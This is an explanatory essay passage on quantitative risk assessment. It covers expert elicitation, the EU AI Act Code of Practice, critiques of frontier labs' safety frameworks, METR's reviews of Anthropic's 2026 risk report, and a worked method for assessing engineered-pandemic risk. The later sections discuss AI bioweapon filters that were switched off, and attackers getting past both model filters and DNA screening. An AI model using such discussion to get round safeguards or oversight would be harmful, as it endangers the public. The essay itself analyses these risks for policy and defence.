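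Bamber and Aspinall asked experts on rising sea levels for the same estimate twice, two years apart, without letting them look up their first answer. An expert whose answer changes a lot may be guessing, but Beard and colleagues point out that the expert may also have learned something.

Another option is to plant a known hazard in a test system, or give analysts the documents from before a past disaster, and see which technique reveals the problem. Analysts who recognise the disaster will have an unfair advantage. Both are good tests of whether a technique finds familiar kinds of failure, but they can't measure how well it finds unknown kinds. Agreement between teams has a similar weakness, because the teams may all have learned from the same textbook.

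### AI rules and practice in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets safety obligations for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance by other means, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

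The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to identify risks to society, write scenarios for each one, test the AI model, and build a model of how the harm could happen. They must also estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. Methods for modelling and estimating risk must be at least "state-of-the-art", but the Code doesn't prescribe a particular technique.

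These requirements cover societal harm and combine scenarios with estimates, which is more than many company frameworks do. Their weakness is that a company may report its estimate as "moderate", or as a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, instead of as a probability distribution. Two companies could use the same words for probabilities that differ by a factor of 1,000.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the companies must normally define tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also leave a safety margin for errors that takes into account how accurate similar assessments have been. The tiers resemble the thresholds that AI developers already used.

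Such thresholds let developers test for a capability before anyone is harmed. But Touzet and colleagues, like Murray and colleagues, object that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. A model that 20 employees use in a locked room and an identical model that anyone can download have the same capabilities but pose very different risks. In the five industries Touzet and colleagues studied, including nuclear power and aviation, regulators combine fixed requirements with estimates of probability. AI thresholds could serve as the fixed requirements, but developers would still need the estimates.

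In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticized the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI more harshly in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Their paper was part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, although authors in the series speak only for themselves. They found that none of the five frameworks stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or included a process for estimating its probability. The developers listed risks they could foresee but didn't estimate the total risk, which includes risks nobody had thought of.

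Collman and colleagues also objected that the frameworks neglected false negatives, where a test fails to detect a dangerous ability. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having such an ability, and the test misses it 20% of the time but never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, there is still a 2.2% chance that it has the ability. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on what the model could do with the ability, so the developer needs to know the probability as well as the test result.

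They expect that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptable, and that companies avoid publishing one for this reason. The claim about motives is hard to test, because a company might also withhold an estimate it considers too unreliable. Their case for publishing numbers doesn't depend on that claim, because critics could examine a published figure whatever companies' reasons for withholding one now. Some of the frameworks have since changed, and Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports.

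Those reports still use words for the overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a long argument with numbered claims. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, is low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from these words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

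A dispute over another part of the report concerned a number close to a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two parts. The company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

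Brinsa reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably already crossed that threshold.

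"Less than two" accurately described the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2 and the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 44% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would reduce that chance. A range would have shown readers how close the company was to its threshold, and an outside reviewer could have checked it.

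The review also shows how much evaluation depends on access. METR could detect the difference because it had read the private version. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because the company said it could help other developers move faster. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had assessed a different section under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but even an unused veto is a problem because the public can't know whether a company has blocked other, less favourable reviews.

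### Choosing techniques for an engineered pandemic

Suppose a government wants to know how someone could cause a pandemic with an engineered virus, by accident or on purpose, and what it should do about it. It decides to count deaths in every country and to include outcomes that seem very unlikely. It could then use these techniques in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Two typologies.** One sorts the possible pandemics by who starts them, such as a careless researcher, a terrorist group or a state. The other sorts them by which protection fails. Together they reveal combinations that nobody has considered, such as a state laboratory whose own staff steal a virus.
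2. **Scenario analysis.** For each important combination, a mixed group of virologists, police, hospital managers and members of the public describes how events could unfold. The organiser asks for "surprising" outcomes as well as likely ones. This adds the failures that follow a release, such as border closures that cut off the supply of medicines.
3. **Bow ties, fault trees and STPA.** A bow tie shows where the safeguards are, and a fault tree shows which failures have to happen together. STPA adds the ways in which people or software could give the wrong command.
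4. **An epidemic model.** Specialists adapt an existing model to estimate how many people each kind of virus would kill. This gives a range of consequences, including the extreme ones.
5. **A Bayesian network.** The analyst connects the attempt, the safeguards, the spread and the response, so that each probability depends on what has already happened.
6. **The IDEA protocol.** Experts supply the probabilities that records and tests can't. The analyst keeps their reasons and reports any large disagreement.
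7. **Monte Carlo simulation and an F–N diagram.** The analyst uses importance sampling so that rare combinations appear often enough to study, then plots the frequency of each death toll with a range around it.

The third step needs inspections as well as diagrams. AI developers use filters to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters didn't run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. A bow-tie diagram would have listed the filters as a safeguard throughout those 11 months, unless someone had checked whether they were running.

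The network matters because one attacker may be able to defeat several safeguards. Suppose a filter on an AI model stops 90% of attackers, and companies that sell DNA also stop 90% by screening orders for dangerous sequences. If the two safeguards are independent, 1% of attackers get past both. But if half of the attackers skilled enough to get past the filter can also get past the screening, 5% get past both.

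Experts may resist the questions in the sixth step. Beard and colleagues report that when Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, some denied that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. Most then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One still thought it impossible, but now on the grounds that public health measures would always stop the outbreak. The analyst can put that reason into the network as a probability that the response fails, and test how much the result depends on it. The specialists didn't want Manheim to quote them, so anonymity is important too.

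Cross-impact analysis isn't necessary here because the network already covers the interactions. A risk matrix would hide the differences between the worst outcomes. The network has no loops, which could be a problem if, for example, public panic makes the response worse and a worse response causes more panic. In that case, a causal map can help the analyst decide which events to repeat in the network for each week.

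The government can then look for the probabilities that would change its decision. Suppose it can afford either better DNA screening, which would halve the risk from deliberate attacks, or vaccine factories, which would prevent 30% of the deaths in any engineered pandemic. Screening saves more lives only if deliberate attacks account for more than 60% of the expected deaths. Experts may be able to agree on whether that is true even if their estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of 100.

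Deciding whether to build the factories at all requires an estimate of the total risk. If the factories cost $300 million a year, an average pandemic would kill 10 million people, and the government values each life at $2 million, the factories are worth building if the chance of a pandemic is above 1 in 20,000 a year. If the whole range on the F–N diagram is above that threshold, the government doesn't need a better estimate. If the range includes the threshold, the next step is to study the assumptions that move the result across it.

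A second team should repeat the first three steps without seeing the first team's work, since a missing route to a pandemic would affect every later step. The government can publish the F–N diagram and the main assumptions, but it should show the detailed fault trees only to cleared reviewers, because the trees would help an attacker.
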